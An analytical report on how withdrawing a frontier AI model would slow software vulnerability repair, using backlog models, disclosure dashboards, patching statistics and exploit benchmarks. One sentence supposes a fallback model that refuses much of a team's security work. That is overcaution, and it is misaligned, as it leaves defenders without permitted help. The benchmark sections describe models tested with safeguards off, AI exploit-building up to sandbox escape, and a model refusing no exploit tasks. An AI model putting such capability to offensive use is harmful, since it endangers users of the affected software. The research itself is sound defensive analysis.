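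Rescorla's answer also changes when attackers can find flaws easily. *Toward a Theory of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* (Canann, 2019) showed that disclosure can be the best policy only when attackers can easily find zero-days, because keeping the flaws secret then protects nobody. The kernel developers have acted on much the same reasoning. Their documentation now requires people to report AI-found bugs publicly, according to Tom's Hardware (2026). If a kernel maintainer loses access to a model while fixing one of those bugs, the maintainer can't extend a period of secrecy because the bug is already public, and users are exposed from the first day.

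### What accumulates when repairs fall behind

Sistany (2026), in *After Cheap Discovery*, measures the result of slow repair with a ratio called coverage, the number of flaws fixed divided by the number identified. A team that has identified 900 flaws and fixed 630 has a coverage of 70% and 270 known but unfixed flaws. Sistany counts a flaw as identified once someone has confirmed it, removed duplicates and tied it to a particular release. It counts as fixed only when it is gone from the shipped product, so a workaround that blocks the attack doesn't qualify. This rule is hard on a team during an outage, when workarounds may be most of what it can still produce, but Sistany would let the team report them separately.

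The flaws a team has found but not yet fixed tend to be hard to fix and valuable to an attacker, though not all of them are. Teams tend to clear the easy fixes first. The harder ones often involve the architecture, such as a trust boundary drawn in the wrong place between two services, and such flaws can be valuable to an attacker because everything built on the mistake inherits it. Sistany concedes that memory errors in code that reads untrusted files are an important exception, since they are usually easy to fix and very valuable. The list itself is also worth stealing, because a tracker full of confirmed, reproducible flaws spares the thief the work of finding them.

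The coverage ratio can mislead during a withdrawal because it rises if the team stops finding flaws but still fixes a few each day. A manager who watched only that number would mistake the outage for an improvement. Sistany proposes reporting the scope of the search alongside the ratio, so that a fall in searching is visible.

### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented. A team has 900 reported flaws on day 0, all with a 90-day deadline. It fixes 12 a day with the model and 3 a day without it. With no interruption it finishes on day 75, which leaves 15 days to spare.

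The team fixes nine fewer flaws each day without the model, a loss of three-quarters of a normal day's work. An outage of L days therefore delays the finish by L(1 − 3/12) days if the model returns before the work is done. The team can absorb 20 days of outage. In the table, every outage starts on day 40, when the team has fixed 480 flaws and has 420 left.

| Outage starting on day 40 | Delay | Last fix | Flaws unfixed on day 90 |
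|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | Day 75 | 0 |
| 19 days | 14.25 days | Day 89.25 | 0 |
| 30 days | 22.5 days | Day 97.5 | 90 |
| The model never returns | 105 days | Day 180 | 270 |

The 19-day outage, as long as Fable 5's absence in June, uses up nearly all the slack without causing a missed deadline. It still does harm, because the 420 remaining flaws stay open about 13 days longer on average. At Rescorla's half-life of two and a half years, people outside the team, some of them friendly, would rediscover about four more flaws than without the outage. If the half-life were 30 days, another invented figure but perhaps nearer to the kernel developers' experience, they would rediscover about 29 more.

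Counting missed deadlines also understates how much worse a permanent loss is than a 30-day one. After the 30-day outage, the team clears its 90 overdue flaws in just over a week, so they are public and unfixed for an average of less than four days. If the model never returns, the 270 overdue flaws are public and unfixed for an average of 45 days. The permanent loss therefore causes three times as many overdue flaws but 36 times as many total days of exposure.

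Each day that a permanent loss of access is delayed lets the team fix nine more flaws in time. If the loss comes on day 70 or later, the team can still fix all the remaining flaws by hand.

### Changing the assumptions

The most important assumption is that the team's rate falls from 12 fixes a day to 3. Sistany argues that writing a patch usually takes less time than working out what else the change affects, carrying it over to older supported versions and fitting it into a release schedule. If losing the model cut the rate only to 10 a day, a 30-day outage would set the team back five days and it would still meet every deadline. Sistany says this argument is untested and knows of no published breakdown of repair costs that would settle it. Models can also help with some of the work beyond writing the patch, particularly testing.

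The order in which the team fixes flaws could change the result in either direction. A team that fixes the easy flaws first will fix the last 90 more slowly than 12 a day. But Sistany thinks automated repair is weakest on architectural changes, so losing the model might slow the team least on those harder flaws. If the team had started with the most dangerous flaws, the 90 left at the deadline would matter less.

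The assumed slack may also be too generous. A team that needed all 90 days would have 171 flaws unfixed at the deadline after a 19-day outage. Real programmes can have even less slack. *SoK* found that the most recent median repair time at the Zero Day Initiative, which buys and reports flaws, was longer than the programme's deadline.

In practice, new flaws would keep arriving. *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (2026) treats repair as a queue, which grows whenever findings arrive faster than the organisation can deal with them. Suppose a team using the model finds 10 new flaws a day and fixes 12, so its backlog shrinks by two a day. If it loses the model and then finds only one flaw a day and fixes three, the backlog still shrinks by two a day, even though the team is fixing a quarter as many flaws and leaving those it no longer finds for someone else to discover.

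If the 10 new flaws a day come from outside researchers who use a different model, the backlog grows by seven a day, or 133 over a 19-day outage. A maintainer is worst off when it loses its model while the people sending it reports keep theirs. The visible backlog may also undercount the flaws awaiting repair, since Mosk suggests that limited repair capacity could already be delaying the disclosure of flaws that finders know about.

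Extending the deadline helps keep the details from being published before the fixes are ready, but it does not make the fixes arrive sooner. After the 30-day outage, the team needs only seven and a half extra days, because it had slack and kept working. Adding a day for every day of outage would keep the details secret for much longer than necessary. If the model never returns, the team needs 90 extra days, which doubles the deadline. Over a period that long, it becomes a serious worry that someone else will find the same flaws, particularly those that common models can find.

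Vendors also ship many fixes in batches. Suppose this vendor releases updates every 30 days and accepts no changes in the last five days before each release. Without an outage, all the fixes are ready for the day-90 release. After the 19-day outage, fixes for 51 flaws miss the day-85 cut-off and wait until day 120, by which time the flaws' details have been public for a month. An outage of up to 13 days would not have changed the day-90 release, because every fix would still have met the cut-off.

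### Whether attackers lose the model too

In the example so far, attackers carry on as before. If they depended on the same model, the withdrawal would slow them too. Landolt and colleagues built a game that helps show how much this matters. In each week-long round, the defender and the attacker each attempt one step. The defender has to find a flaw, write a patch, test it and ship it, and users then take about nine weeks to install it. The attacker has to find the flaw and build an exploit, or reverse-engineer the patch once it is out. A better model raises the chance of completing each step in a given week.

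In this game, defenders gain little when both sides get a better model. When the shared model improved from GPT-4o to Claude Mythos Preview, the defender's score rose only from −13.79 to −13.22, where zero means no damage and no spending, and the frequency of attacks rose from 0.27 to 0.34. When only the defender had Mythos Preview and the attacker had the older Claude Opus 4.6, the score improved to −9.47 and the attack frequency fell to 0.26. Landolt and colleagues conclude that the gap in capability between the two sides matters more than the level they share. If so, taking a model away from both sides may leave the balance between them roughly unchanged.

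The paper does not cover a withdrawal, but its weekly success rates can give a rough idea of one. The table below is for a flaw that the defender has already found and the attacker has not yet found. In it, anyone without Mythos Preview uses Opus 4.6.

| Who has Mythos Preview | Average time for the defender to ship a fix | Average time for the attacker to build an exploit |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 6.9 weeks | 7.1 weeks |
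| Neither | 8.6 weeks | 11.7 weeks |
| Only the attacker | 8.6 weeks | 7.1 weeks |
| Only the defender | 6.9 weeks | 11.7 weeks |

On these figures, the defender benefits if both sides lose the model, because Mythos Preview improved on Opus 4.6 most in building exploits. If only the defender loses it, the attacker goes from about level to a week and a half ahead.

The success rates are weak evidence because five simulated security experts, all running on GPT-5.1, estimated them from benchmark results. The table also assumes that the loss lasts for the whole race. A three-week gap would delay the defender by only about four days. At these rates, falling back from Mythos Preview to Opus 4.6 slows repairs by about a fifth, compared with three-quarters in the invented example. That example therefore fits a team with no good fallback model, or one whose fallback refuses much of its security work.

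*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) separates sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies and organised criminals, from opportunists, who have fewer ways to replace a model. A sophisticated group may be able to steal a model's files, train a copy on its answers, buy access through a middleman or switch to a foreign model. In Commey's model, restricting access gives sophisticated adversaries an advantage over defenders if and only if they find substitutes faster than defenders do.

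Under the illustrative figures, finding a substitute takes sophisticated adversaries about 13 months on average and defenders about 17. At those rates, only about 5% of the adversaries and 4% of the defenders who had no substitute when a 19-day outage began would find one before it ended. The balance in a short outage therefore depends mostly on who already has a substitute on the first day, which in turn depends on how good the rival models already are.

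Whether a substitute model is good enough depends on the task. A model that can find a flaw may be no help in reconstructing an intrusion or getting a patch deployed. Attackers may need less from a substitute than defenders do, because they may need only one exploitable flaw, while defenders have to deal with all of them.

Commey also considers a state that already has an adequate substitute for the model. Restriction then leaves the state as capable as before but deprives defenders of something useful. Restriction is worthwhile only if it prevents enough misuse by opportunists, or enough risk of a rare and very large loss, to outweigh the harm to defenders. The analysis is about whether to release a model's files, and Commey lists sudden withdrawal among the risks it omits, so it is a better guide to the direction of an interruption's effect than to its size.

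If a provider switches off a hosted model for everyone, hijacked accounts stop working along with legitimate ones. A stolen copy of the model would still run. If the provider blocks only users of certain nationalities, a criminal with an approved company's password keeps access while a foreign hospital's security team loses it.

### Whether to give notice

The best argument for withdrawing a model without warning is that a warning would also reach the people misusing it. If they knew they had a week left, they could run searches around the clock, store the exploits and save the model's answers to train a smaller one. They would keep all of this after access ended. At the rates Landolt and colleagues used, an attacker who has already found a flaw has a 26% chance of building an exploit in one more week with Mythos Preview, compared with 14% using Opus 4.6. Those 12 extra percentage points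 are hard to justify for the sake of an orderly handover if the target is a power grid.

This argument is strongest when misuse is already under way, the model gives attackers something they can't get elsewhere, and few defenders are in the middle of work that depends on it. The June withdrawal met the last condition, since both models were three days old. Anthropic's tests of weaker models make it doubtful that attackers would have lost anything they couldn't get elsewhere. When a provider retires a model to save money or make room for a successor, there is no comparable case for withholding notice.

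Advance notice can help defenders a good deal. If the team in the example is going to lose the model for good on day 40, an extra week of access cuts the number of flaws unfixed at the deadline from 270 to 207. A proper handover could help more. If good notes and reusable tests raised the team's unaided rate from three fixes a day to five, it would fix 100 more flaws in the remaining 50 days.

Much of that handover consists of copying the team's records out of the provider's tools, which requires no new answers from the model. A provider could therefore stop all new work immediately and leave past sessions readable for a few days. Misusers could read their past sessions too, but they would gain little because they have already seen the model's answers.

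The provider could also withdraw the model in stages, from the general public first and from vetted defenders last. Defenders would then briefly have a better model than most attackers, the gap Landolt and colleagues found most protective. The June restoration roughly followed the reverse order, starting with approved organisations, but the shutdown cut everyone off at once.

A staged withdrawal would fail if the misuse came from inside the vetted group, or if a government order covered everyone in it. A private warning to hundreds of organisations would probably leak, so the provider would have to cut off the public before telling the vetted defenders how long they had left.

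## Measurements of flaws found but not yet fixed

The worked example's figure of 900 open flaws was invented. Anthropic publishes running totals for the flaws it finds by scanning open-source software with Claude, so outsiders can follow that real list fairly closely. By 22 May 2026, three weeks before the withdrawal, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to maintainers and knew of patches for 97. By 2 November, the number of reported flaws without a known patch had tripled.

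### Anthropic's counts, from first lead to patch

Anthropic's dashboard tracks findings through each stage of its disclosure process. A post on the Openwall website quoted the May totals for reports and patches a day after they appeared, and the quoted figures match Anthropic's page from that date.

| Stage | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate flaws from Claude | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Candidates reviewed | 1,900 | 6,376 |
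| Confirmed as real | 1,726 | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers after review | 467 | 1,862 |
| Reported to maintainers unchecked | 1,129 | 3,225 |
| All reports | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Reports that maintainers acknowledged | 1,451 | 3,635 |
| Known patches | 97 | 629 |
| Reported, with no known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a candidate as any distinct crash or suspected flaw that Claude produced, before anyone has checked it. Six outside security firms review candidates, but roughly two-thirds of Anthropic's reports to maintainers have gone out without that review, often because a maintainer had asked for every candidate.

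Anthropic calls human triage "the rate limiting step" and says it and its partners have confirmed many flaws that they lack the capacity to report. Based on the table, there were at most 1,259 confirmed but unreported flaws in May and 4,147 in November. The true numbers are lower because the confirmed flaws include duplicates and some that maintainers are unlikely to fix.

In May, Anthropic gave a more direct count of serious open-source flaws. It had reported 530 flaws of high or critical severity, of which maintainers had patched 75, and another 827 confirmed ones had not yet been reported. That left about 1,280 serious flaws that were documented but, to Anthropic's knowledge, not fixed. For some of the reported flaws, the severity rating was only Claude's estimate.

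No count of unfixed flaws exists for 12 June. VulnCheck noted on 9 June that Anthropic had not updated its public ledger of findings since launching it three weeks earlier, and the next update came around the end of August. Garrity (2026) then sorted the ledger's entries for VulnCheck in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*. His categories imply about 2,300 reports to maintainers, and the dashboard listed 421 patches at that point, so about 1,900 flaws were still open in early September, up from about 1,500 in late May. The number on 12 June was probably closer to 1,500. With no totals between late May and early September, the dashboard can't show whether patching slowed while Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were off.

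Since September, reporting has sped up far more than patching. Between May and early September, Anthropic's totals grew by about 6 reports and 3 patches a day. From then until 2 November, they grew by about 50 reports and 4 patches a day. Patches for many of the autumn reports may still come, but maintainers received eight times as many reports a day and patched only slightly faster, as one would expect if their time limits patching. The share of reports they acknowledged also fell, from 91% in May to 71% by November.

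Anthropic said the number of patches was low in May partly because it was still early in the 90-day disclosure period. By 2 November that explanation largely no longer applied, because every report sent by 22 May was at least 164 days old. Even if all 629 patches had gone to those reports, 967 of them would still have had none, unless Anthropic has since withdrawn many as duplicates or false alarms.

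Anthropic gave two other reasons, and both still apply. First, it misses some patches that maintainers release without an advisory. It uses Claude to look for these patches, so a withdrawal could also disrupt the counting. Second, maintainers were overloaded, and some had asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to design patches.

Anthropic also said in May that a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average. That average can only cover the 75 of the 530 flaws that maintainers had already patched, so it mostly reflects flaws that were quick to patch.

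### Why other totals are lower

In November, several accounts gave a much smaller number of fixes than the dashboard's 629. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reported 217, a figure from VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). According to Cornelißen's *Glasswing* (2026), the 217 are ledger entries with the status "fixed", while the 629 covers every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, whether or not they answered the report.

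The choice of count matters most for the trend. Between September and November, VulnCheck counted 15 new fixes, while the dashboard's total rose by 208. The larger figure is the better measure of repair, but it is still small compared with the growth in reports.

Anthropic labels an entry a duplicate when it describes the same bug as another of Anthropic's own findings. VulnCheck also counted about 1,670 duplicates, up from 2 in September, and took the rise as a sign that other people were finding the flaws first, but Anthropic's definition doesn't support that interpretation. There is direct evidence of rediscovery for far fewer flaws. Garrity found 18 that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them.

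The duplicates did create extra work for maintainers. According to Poireault, Anthropic said on 8 October that it had sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports. By November the dashboard listed only 3,225, because Anthropic had stopped counting duplicates and some withdrawn findings. Maintainers had presumably received well over a thousand reports that were repeats or mistakes.

The open list also contains false alarms. Cornelißen points out that Anthropic's figure of 94.2% true findings covers only the 17% of candidates that reviewers have checked. The share can be much lower among unchecked reports. The curl project, which maintains a widely used tool for transferring data, received 45 reports from Anthropic. Of the 34 that its maintainer Daniel Stenberg had reviewed by 6 November, 19 were not vulnerabilities, 6 were of low severity, and the rest were awaiting a decision.

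If 19 in 34 of all the unchecked reports were wrong, the 4,458 open flaws would shrink to about 2,700. That rate comes from one heavily examined project, which is a poor basis for the estimate, but it gives a sense of how far the total could fall. Claude's severity ratings need a similar discount. Among flaws in the ledger rated by both Claude and maintainers, Garrity found that Claude had rated 91.5% high or critical, while maintainers had rated only 51.3% that way.

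Careful checking may also raise the share of flaws that maintainers fix. Cornelißen runs a small AI-assisted search that verifies every finding before reporting it, and says that maintainers have fixed 80% of the 120 flaws it reported. The search averaged 8 reports per project, close to Anthropic's 7.5, so volume doesn't obviously explain the difference in fix rates. But the projects may have been more responsive.

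The security writer Bruce Schneier complained in June, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, that almost nobody had patched the flaws and that Anthropic was asking the public to trust it about the rest. The ledger partly addresses his complaint because each entry contains a hash, a fingerprint computed from the finding's details. Once Anthropic publishes those details, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that the company hasn't changed them since posting it. Until then, outsiders can't check whether an entry describes a serious flaw or a mistake.

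### The firms that had Mythos Preview

Anthropic's dashboard leaves out the flaws Glasswing's partners find in their own products. Mosk measured part of that using all 176,384 CVE records published between January 2024 and October 2026, plus 720 flaws that appear only in China's national database. Mosk mainly compared 13 large American firms (the twelve launch partners and IBM) with 267 Chinese firms. Anthropic's terms bar Chinese-owned companies, so none of the Chinese firms could join Glasswing later and weaken the comparison.

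Mosk took the change in disclosures at the American firms after they got access and subtracted the change at the Chinese firms. This method, called difference-in-differences, is sound only if the two groups' disclosures would have grown at the same percentage rate without access. Mosk found no clear divergence between the groups before the American firms got access, and found no effect when he repeated the analysis with a false launch date one year earlier.

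Disclosures at the firms with access rose by about 120% relative to the Chinese firms, or about 36 more per firm each month, from a starting level of 29. Disclosures of high-impact flaws rose to about two and a half times their earlier number, so the extra disclosures were not all trivial. The simple average rose even more, to about 116 a month. Mosk's main estimate is lower largely because it averages percentage growth across firms, so Google's huge increase counts for no more than CrowdStrike's tiny one. Epoch AI, a research organisation, also found a spike in disclosures of serious flaws at a different group of 21 organisations.

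Other comparisons give smaller effects. Relative to 26 large firms outside China, the increase was about 40% up to the end of May, with weaker statistical evidence. After accounting for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February, Mosk attributed an increase of about 63% to Mythos Preview. This estimate is more useful to a firm that might lose Mythos but keep Opus. It is rough because launch partners were already using Mythos Preview in March, before the date from which Mosk counts its effect.

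Mosk found no sign that the extra flaws slowed repairs. The Zero Day Initiative records when it reports a flaw to a vendor and when the vendor ships a fix. Across 658 such reports, firms with access if anything became somewhat faster relative to other vendors, and the data make a slowdown of more than about 13% unlikely. Before they had the model, these firms were already slow, fixing only 28% of such flaws within 90 days. Linux distributions such as Debian and Red Hat, whose security teams had no access, kept shipping fixes for the firms' flaws in a median of one day.

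These measurements cover only flaws that vendors fixed and disclosed, so they would miss a flaw that the Zero Day Initiative reported in June and the vendor had not fixed by late October. They also come from vendors that had Mythos Preview. If those vendors kept pace with twice as many flaws because the model was writing their patches, losing it could slow them down, even though Mosk found no slowdown while they had it.

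Attackers exploited a smaller share of the firms' flaws after the launch. The share exploited within a month of publication fell by 0.9 percentage points relative to the Chinese firms, a drop of about two-thirds from its earlier level of 1.4%. Mosk calls the fall suggestive, partly because only 13 firms had access.

Both before and after the launch, the firms published six or seven flaws a month that attackers exploited within three months, while total disclosures rose from about 340 a month to about 675 in April and May. The rise in disclosures alone would cut the share exploited within three months from 1.9% to 1.0%, even if it prevented no attacks. Attackers seem not to have been using most of the extra flaws. Fixing them may prevent later attacks, but six months is too short to tell, and the counts of exploited flaws are too small to show a moderate rise or fall.

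Mosk's choice of Chinese firms also has drawbacks. They are smaller and disclose under stricter state rules. They also have capable AI models of their own, so the 120% measures the effect of having Mythos Preview compared with having other AI tools. That comparison is useful for studying withdrawal, since few defenders who lost Mythos would be left with no AI.

### No visible dip in June or July

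Mosk's monthly series shows no obvious fall during the withdrawal. The firms' disclosures had passed four times their 2025 average by June, and averaged about 1,900 a month from June to September. Microsoft's disclosures rose from about 178 a month in April and May to 592, and Google's from 267 to 671.

These figures don't measure the effect of the withdrawal, because flaws are published well after they are found. After the firms got access, the median flaw became public 22 days after its CVE number was reserved, and vendors usually reserve a number only once they have accepted or confirmed the flaw. Many of the flaws published in June had therefore been found before the 12th. Any drop in searching would have shown up mainly in July and August, when the June expansion of Glasswing was also affecting the figures.

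There was also little reason to expect disclosures to dip, because the firms had access to Mythos 5 only briefly and at least some of them kept Mythos Preview. Steady disclosures would be good evidence of resilience if the firms had lost both models for long enough to run out of finished work.

### From a released fix to an installed one

Mosk's data end when the vendor releases a fix. Verizon's annual breach report covers the next step, installing the fix, where the results are worse.

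Organisations fully fixed only 26% of the flaws in the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities, down from 38% a year earlier, according to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026). The median time to fix one fully rose from 32 to 43 days. Organisations partly fixed a further 58% and left 16% untouched, according to Blizine (2026). Attackers have already used the flaws in the catalogue, so these are the updates IT departments have most reason to install.

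According to Help Net Security, Verizon's data cover more than 13,000 organisations and incidents from November 2024 to October 2025. The data end about five months before Glasswing began, so flaws that AI found through that programme can't explain the decline. Users were already falling behind when the number of disclosures began to climb.

Customers can fall behind on installing fixes even when a vendor keeps releasing them at its usual speed. The vendor writes a fix once, but each customer has to find the affected machines, test the update, wait until the systems can be taken offline, and repeat this for every supplier. If vendors produce twice as many fixes without taking longer over each one, their customers have twice as many to install with the same staff.

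Patching work doesn't have to grow as fast as the number of flaws. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one Firefox release, which each user installed once. But the work was already growing before Glasswing. The Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation* reports that the median organisation in Verizon's data faced about 50% more known exploited flaws than the year before. The earlier median was 11, according to CyberScoop.

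Abbasi (2026), in *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR*, separates defenders' effort from their workload, using records that the security company Qualys supplied to Verizon. He counts instances, each roughly one flaw on one machine. The median time from detecting an instance to closing it held steady at 9 days. But the number of instances rose by 78% in a year, to 527 million, and the share still open after four weeks rose from 27% to 35%, or 184 million. Verizon's figure of 43 days is much longer, presumably because an organisation has fully fixed a flaw only when it has dealt with the last affected machine.

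Abbasi repeats Verizon's suggestion that patching may have a "speed of light", a limit on how fast any process can go while people must assess and approve each change. Qualys has a commercial interest in this idea because it sells a way around the limit. The steady 9 days are consistent with such a limit, but they would also be consistent with organisations not having hired more people.

Fixes can also be delayed before they reach users. *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi* (Bressers, 2026) introduces research on "backport gaps", where a project has fixed its main code but not the version it has released. Anthropic's count of 629 patched flaws may include some of these. Anthropic's dashboard lists the fixes as released, but the glossary definition requires only that a patch "has landed", which could mean that it is in the code but not yet in a version users can install.

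### How soon attackers follow

Mosk tracked flaws in the Glasswing firms' products that were published between January 2024 and March 2026. By 28 October 2026, Mosk had found 221 that attackers had used. The first evidence of an attack came by the day of publication for 57% of these, within 90 days for another 19%, and later for the rest. These dates are when someone publicly reported an attack, so the attacks themselves may have begun earlier.

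The median delay was zero days for the Glasswing firms' products, 6 for those of the 26 other large firms, and 175 for those of Chinese firms, whose exploited flaws were mostly in routers and cameras. For all remaining vendors it was 17 days, less than half of Verizon's 43-day median for a full fix. These last two figures come from different sets of flaws, but they suggest that attackers often exploit a flaw before a typical organisation has finished patching it.

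There is little evidence from autumn 2026. In October, InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) reported Anil Madhavapeddy's view that AI agents can build working exploits from public clues, which leaves less time between disclosure and attack. Mosk's data can't confirm or refute this yet. Of the Glasswing firms' flaws published since the launch, attackers first exploited only five within 90 days after disclosure, too few to estimate a change in how quickly attacks follow disclosure.

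VulnCheck has so far found evidence of exploitation for only 2 of the 442 flaws with CVE numbers credited to Anthropic. One of the two, in the publishing software Ghost, let anyone without an account read the database. This low rate is reassuring about flaws that have been made public, usually with a fix. It is weaker evidence about the thousands not yet fixed, because an attacker who finds one has a strong incentive to keep it secret.

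Verizon (2026) found that 31% of breaches began with an exploited flaw, making this the most common way into organisations for the first time in the report's 19 years. Installing fixes faster would help against attacks that begin after a flaw is made public. To stop attacks that begin earlier, defenders have to find and fix the flaw sooner, and losing a strong model could matter more for that work.

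### Which steps would stop without a model

A sudden withdrawal would interrupt only some of the work on this backlog.

| Step | Amount waiting | What sets the pace | Effect of losing the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searching for flaws | Unknown | Mostly the model | Search stops or moves to a weaker model |
| Checking Claude's leads | About 31,600 on 2 November | Human reviewers | Little |
| Reporting confirmed flaws | At most about 4,100 | Anthropic's and maintainers' capacity | Little |
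| Writing and testing patches | 4,458 open-source reports; unknown inside companies | Maintainers, or engineers working with a model | Large where the model does much of the work |
| Installing fixes | 184 million instances open after four weeks in 2025 | IT departments | Almost none |

Searching for flaws depends on the model more than any other step, but it also has the largest backlog of leads waiting for review. Reviewers checked about 27 leads a day between May and November. At that rate, they would need more than three years to clear the leads they already have, and would check only about 520 during the 19-day gap in June. They would not have run out of work if Claude had produced no new leads during the gap. The harm would have come from missing a flaw dangerous enough to be reviewed before the others.

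Someone who knows the software has to decide what to do with each report of a flaw. *The next circle of security hell* (Górny, 2026), by a developer of the Linux distribution Gentoo, describes how maintainers have to work out how much a flaw matters, which often depends on how people use the program, and whether a proposed fix is valid or breaks something else. Maintainers who are short of time for these judgements will still be short of time when the model returns.

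Losing a model would disrupt patching most at companies that rely on it. According to Anthropic, Claude Security customers patched more than 2,100 flaws in the product's first three weeks, or about 100 a day, compared with 3 or 4 a day on the open-source list. Anthropic attributes the difference largely to companies fixing their own code, while open-source repairs usually need volunteers. These customers were using Opus 4.7, which the June order did not cover, but an order that included the Opus models would have interrupted their work.

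Outsiders can't count the unfixed flaws at the Glasswing partners that use Mythos Preview to write patches, but they can start from the 10,000 or more serious flaws that Anthropic and about 50 partners had found by late May. The 13 firms in Mosk's study published about 8,900 flaws of every severity between April and September, about 6,800 more than the 2,100 expected at their earlier rate. The two groups of firms don't match exactly, and a company can fix a flaw in its own online service without publishing anything. Even so, many of the May findings were probably still unpublished in the autumn, and some of them unfixed. If the partners had lost Mythos Preview too, repairs to those unfixed flaws would have been the most likely to stall.

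## Tests of what can take over when a model is gone

A company that lost Mythos Preview while repairing its software would probably try another model first, and ask its engineers to work without AI only if that failed. Evaluators have compared other models many times, but mostly on attacking software. Far fewer researchers have studied people who lose an AI tool, and the best of those studies come from outside security.

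### What ExploitBench measures

*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) tests models on 41 known flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser. For each flaw, a model gets the source code, a short description and the patch that fixed it. The model then has 300 turns, each with one round of thinking and one tool use, to build the most powerful attack it can.

A model can earn up to 16 flags for progress on the test. It earns the first few by reaching the repaired lines of code and by crashing the vulnerable version of V8 without crashing the repaired one. It must then gain control of memory inside V8's sandbox, a barrier meant to contain such attacks, and later gain control of memory outside the sandbox. The top flag is for arbitrary code execution, which means running any code the attacker chooses. Software grades the results without an AI judge. For example, to confirm that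 an exploit can read memory outside the sandbox, the grader hides a random number there and checks whether the exploit returns it.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) ran the test in mid-2026 and reported the percentage of flags each model earned. The table shows those scores and three others from CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). GLM-5.2 is an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai.

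| Model | ExploitBench | CTF-Archive | SWE-Bench Verified | PortBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 57.2 | 65.6 | 89.6 | 80.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 40.7 | 70.5 | 81.0 | 78.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 38.1 | 48.4 | 87.1 | 60.7 |
| GLM-5.2 | 21.4 | 39.3 | 75.3 | 41.7 |

CTF-Archive is a set of 285 hacking puzzles. In SWE-Bench Verified, a model fixes problems reported in real open-source projects, and in PortBench it rewrites a working tool in another programming language.

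GPT-5.5 earned about 70% as many ExploitBench flags as Mythos Preview, but it rarely completed an attack. In Lee and Brumley's own runs, Mythos Preview achieved arbitrary code execution on 18 of the 41 flaws. GPT-5.5 did so on one, and only inside OpenAI's command-line tool, while no other public model did so on any. Nine of the 16 flags are for steps before an exploit escapes the sandbox, so a model can earn many flags without producing a usable attack.

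The size of the lead also depends on the target. *ExploitGym* (2026) covers 898 flaws in ordinary programs, V8 and the Linux kernel, and supplies an input that triggers each one. According to figures Mosk quotes, Mythos Preview managed to exploit 157 of these flaws, compared with 120 for GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 scored slightly higher on CAISI's puzzles, though the difference is within the margin of error.

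CAISI tested the hosted models with their system-level safeguards switched off, so the public versions would help less with exploits than the tested versions did. GLM-5.2 would perform roughly as the table shows, because anyone can run the version CAISI tested. In a separate check, it refused none of ten exploit-writing tasks.

### Newer models

Scores have climbed quickly since then. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a perfect ExploitBench score for that model, compared with 78.5% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and 70% for Claude Opus 5. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* gives Z.ai's own figures, which are 78.0% for Mythos 5 and 54.4% for the newer GLM-5.3. If Z.ai's figure is right, GLM-5.3, which anyone can now download, does about as well on this test as Mythos Preview did in the summer.

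A perfect score may partly reflect memory, because old flaws can appear in a model's training data. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a second version of the test, meant to avoid this problem by using 20 serious V8 flaws disclosed between June and August. Astra scored 39.0% on it and Sol 5.5%. This version seems to count only full code execution, so its scores aren't comparable with the original ones. But switching from Astra to Sol lowers the score by about a fifth on the old flaws and about six-sevenths on the new ones. Defenders usually deal with new flaws, so a team that chose its fallback from the original scores could badly underestimate what it would lose.

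The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on ranges, which are simulated networks that a model has to break into step by step. According to UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, solved the hardest range in every completed run, but Sol never solved it.

UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that open-weight models were four to seven months behind hosted ones in July, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found about the same lag for GLM-5.3.

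In July 2026, a joint assessment by UK AISI / CAISI (2026) gave the Chinese model Kimi K3 an ExploitBench score of 32%. Shen (2026) reported in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that the top American models averaged 76.2%. The leading models achieved code execution on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws, and Kimi K3 on none.

Moonshot AI released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and its weights in November. Moonshot said it had cut hacking data before releasing the weights, according to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. But UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that the model matched Mythos 5 on three new ranges, though neither model completed the institute's hardest range. A team that lost Mythos 5 in December could therefore download a model about as good at attacking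 networks. No such model was available to download in June, and teams that lost GPT-6 Astra still had no equivalent in December.

Few hospitals own the hardware to run such a model. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026, *Sovereign by necessity?*). Even at four bits each, those parameters take up 1.4 terabytes, which would fill the memory of about ten of Nvidia's H200 data-centre chips, and running the model requires more memory on top of that. Hospitals could rent the chips. That would make them dependent on a supplier again, but many companies rent out the same hardware, while only one supplies Mythos.

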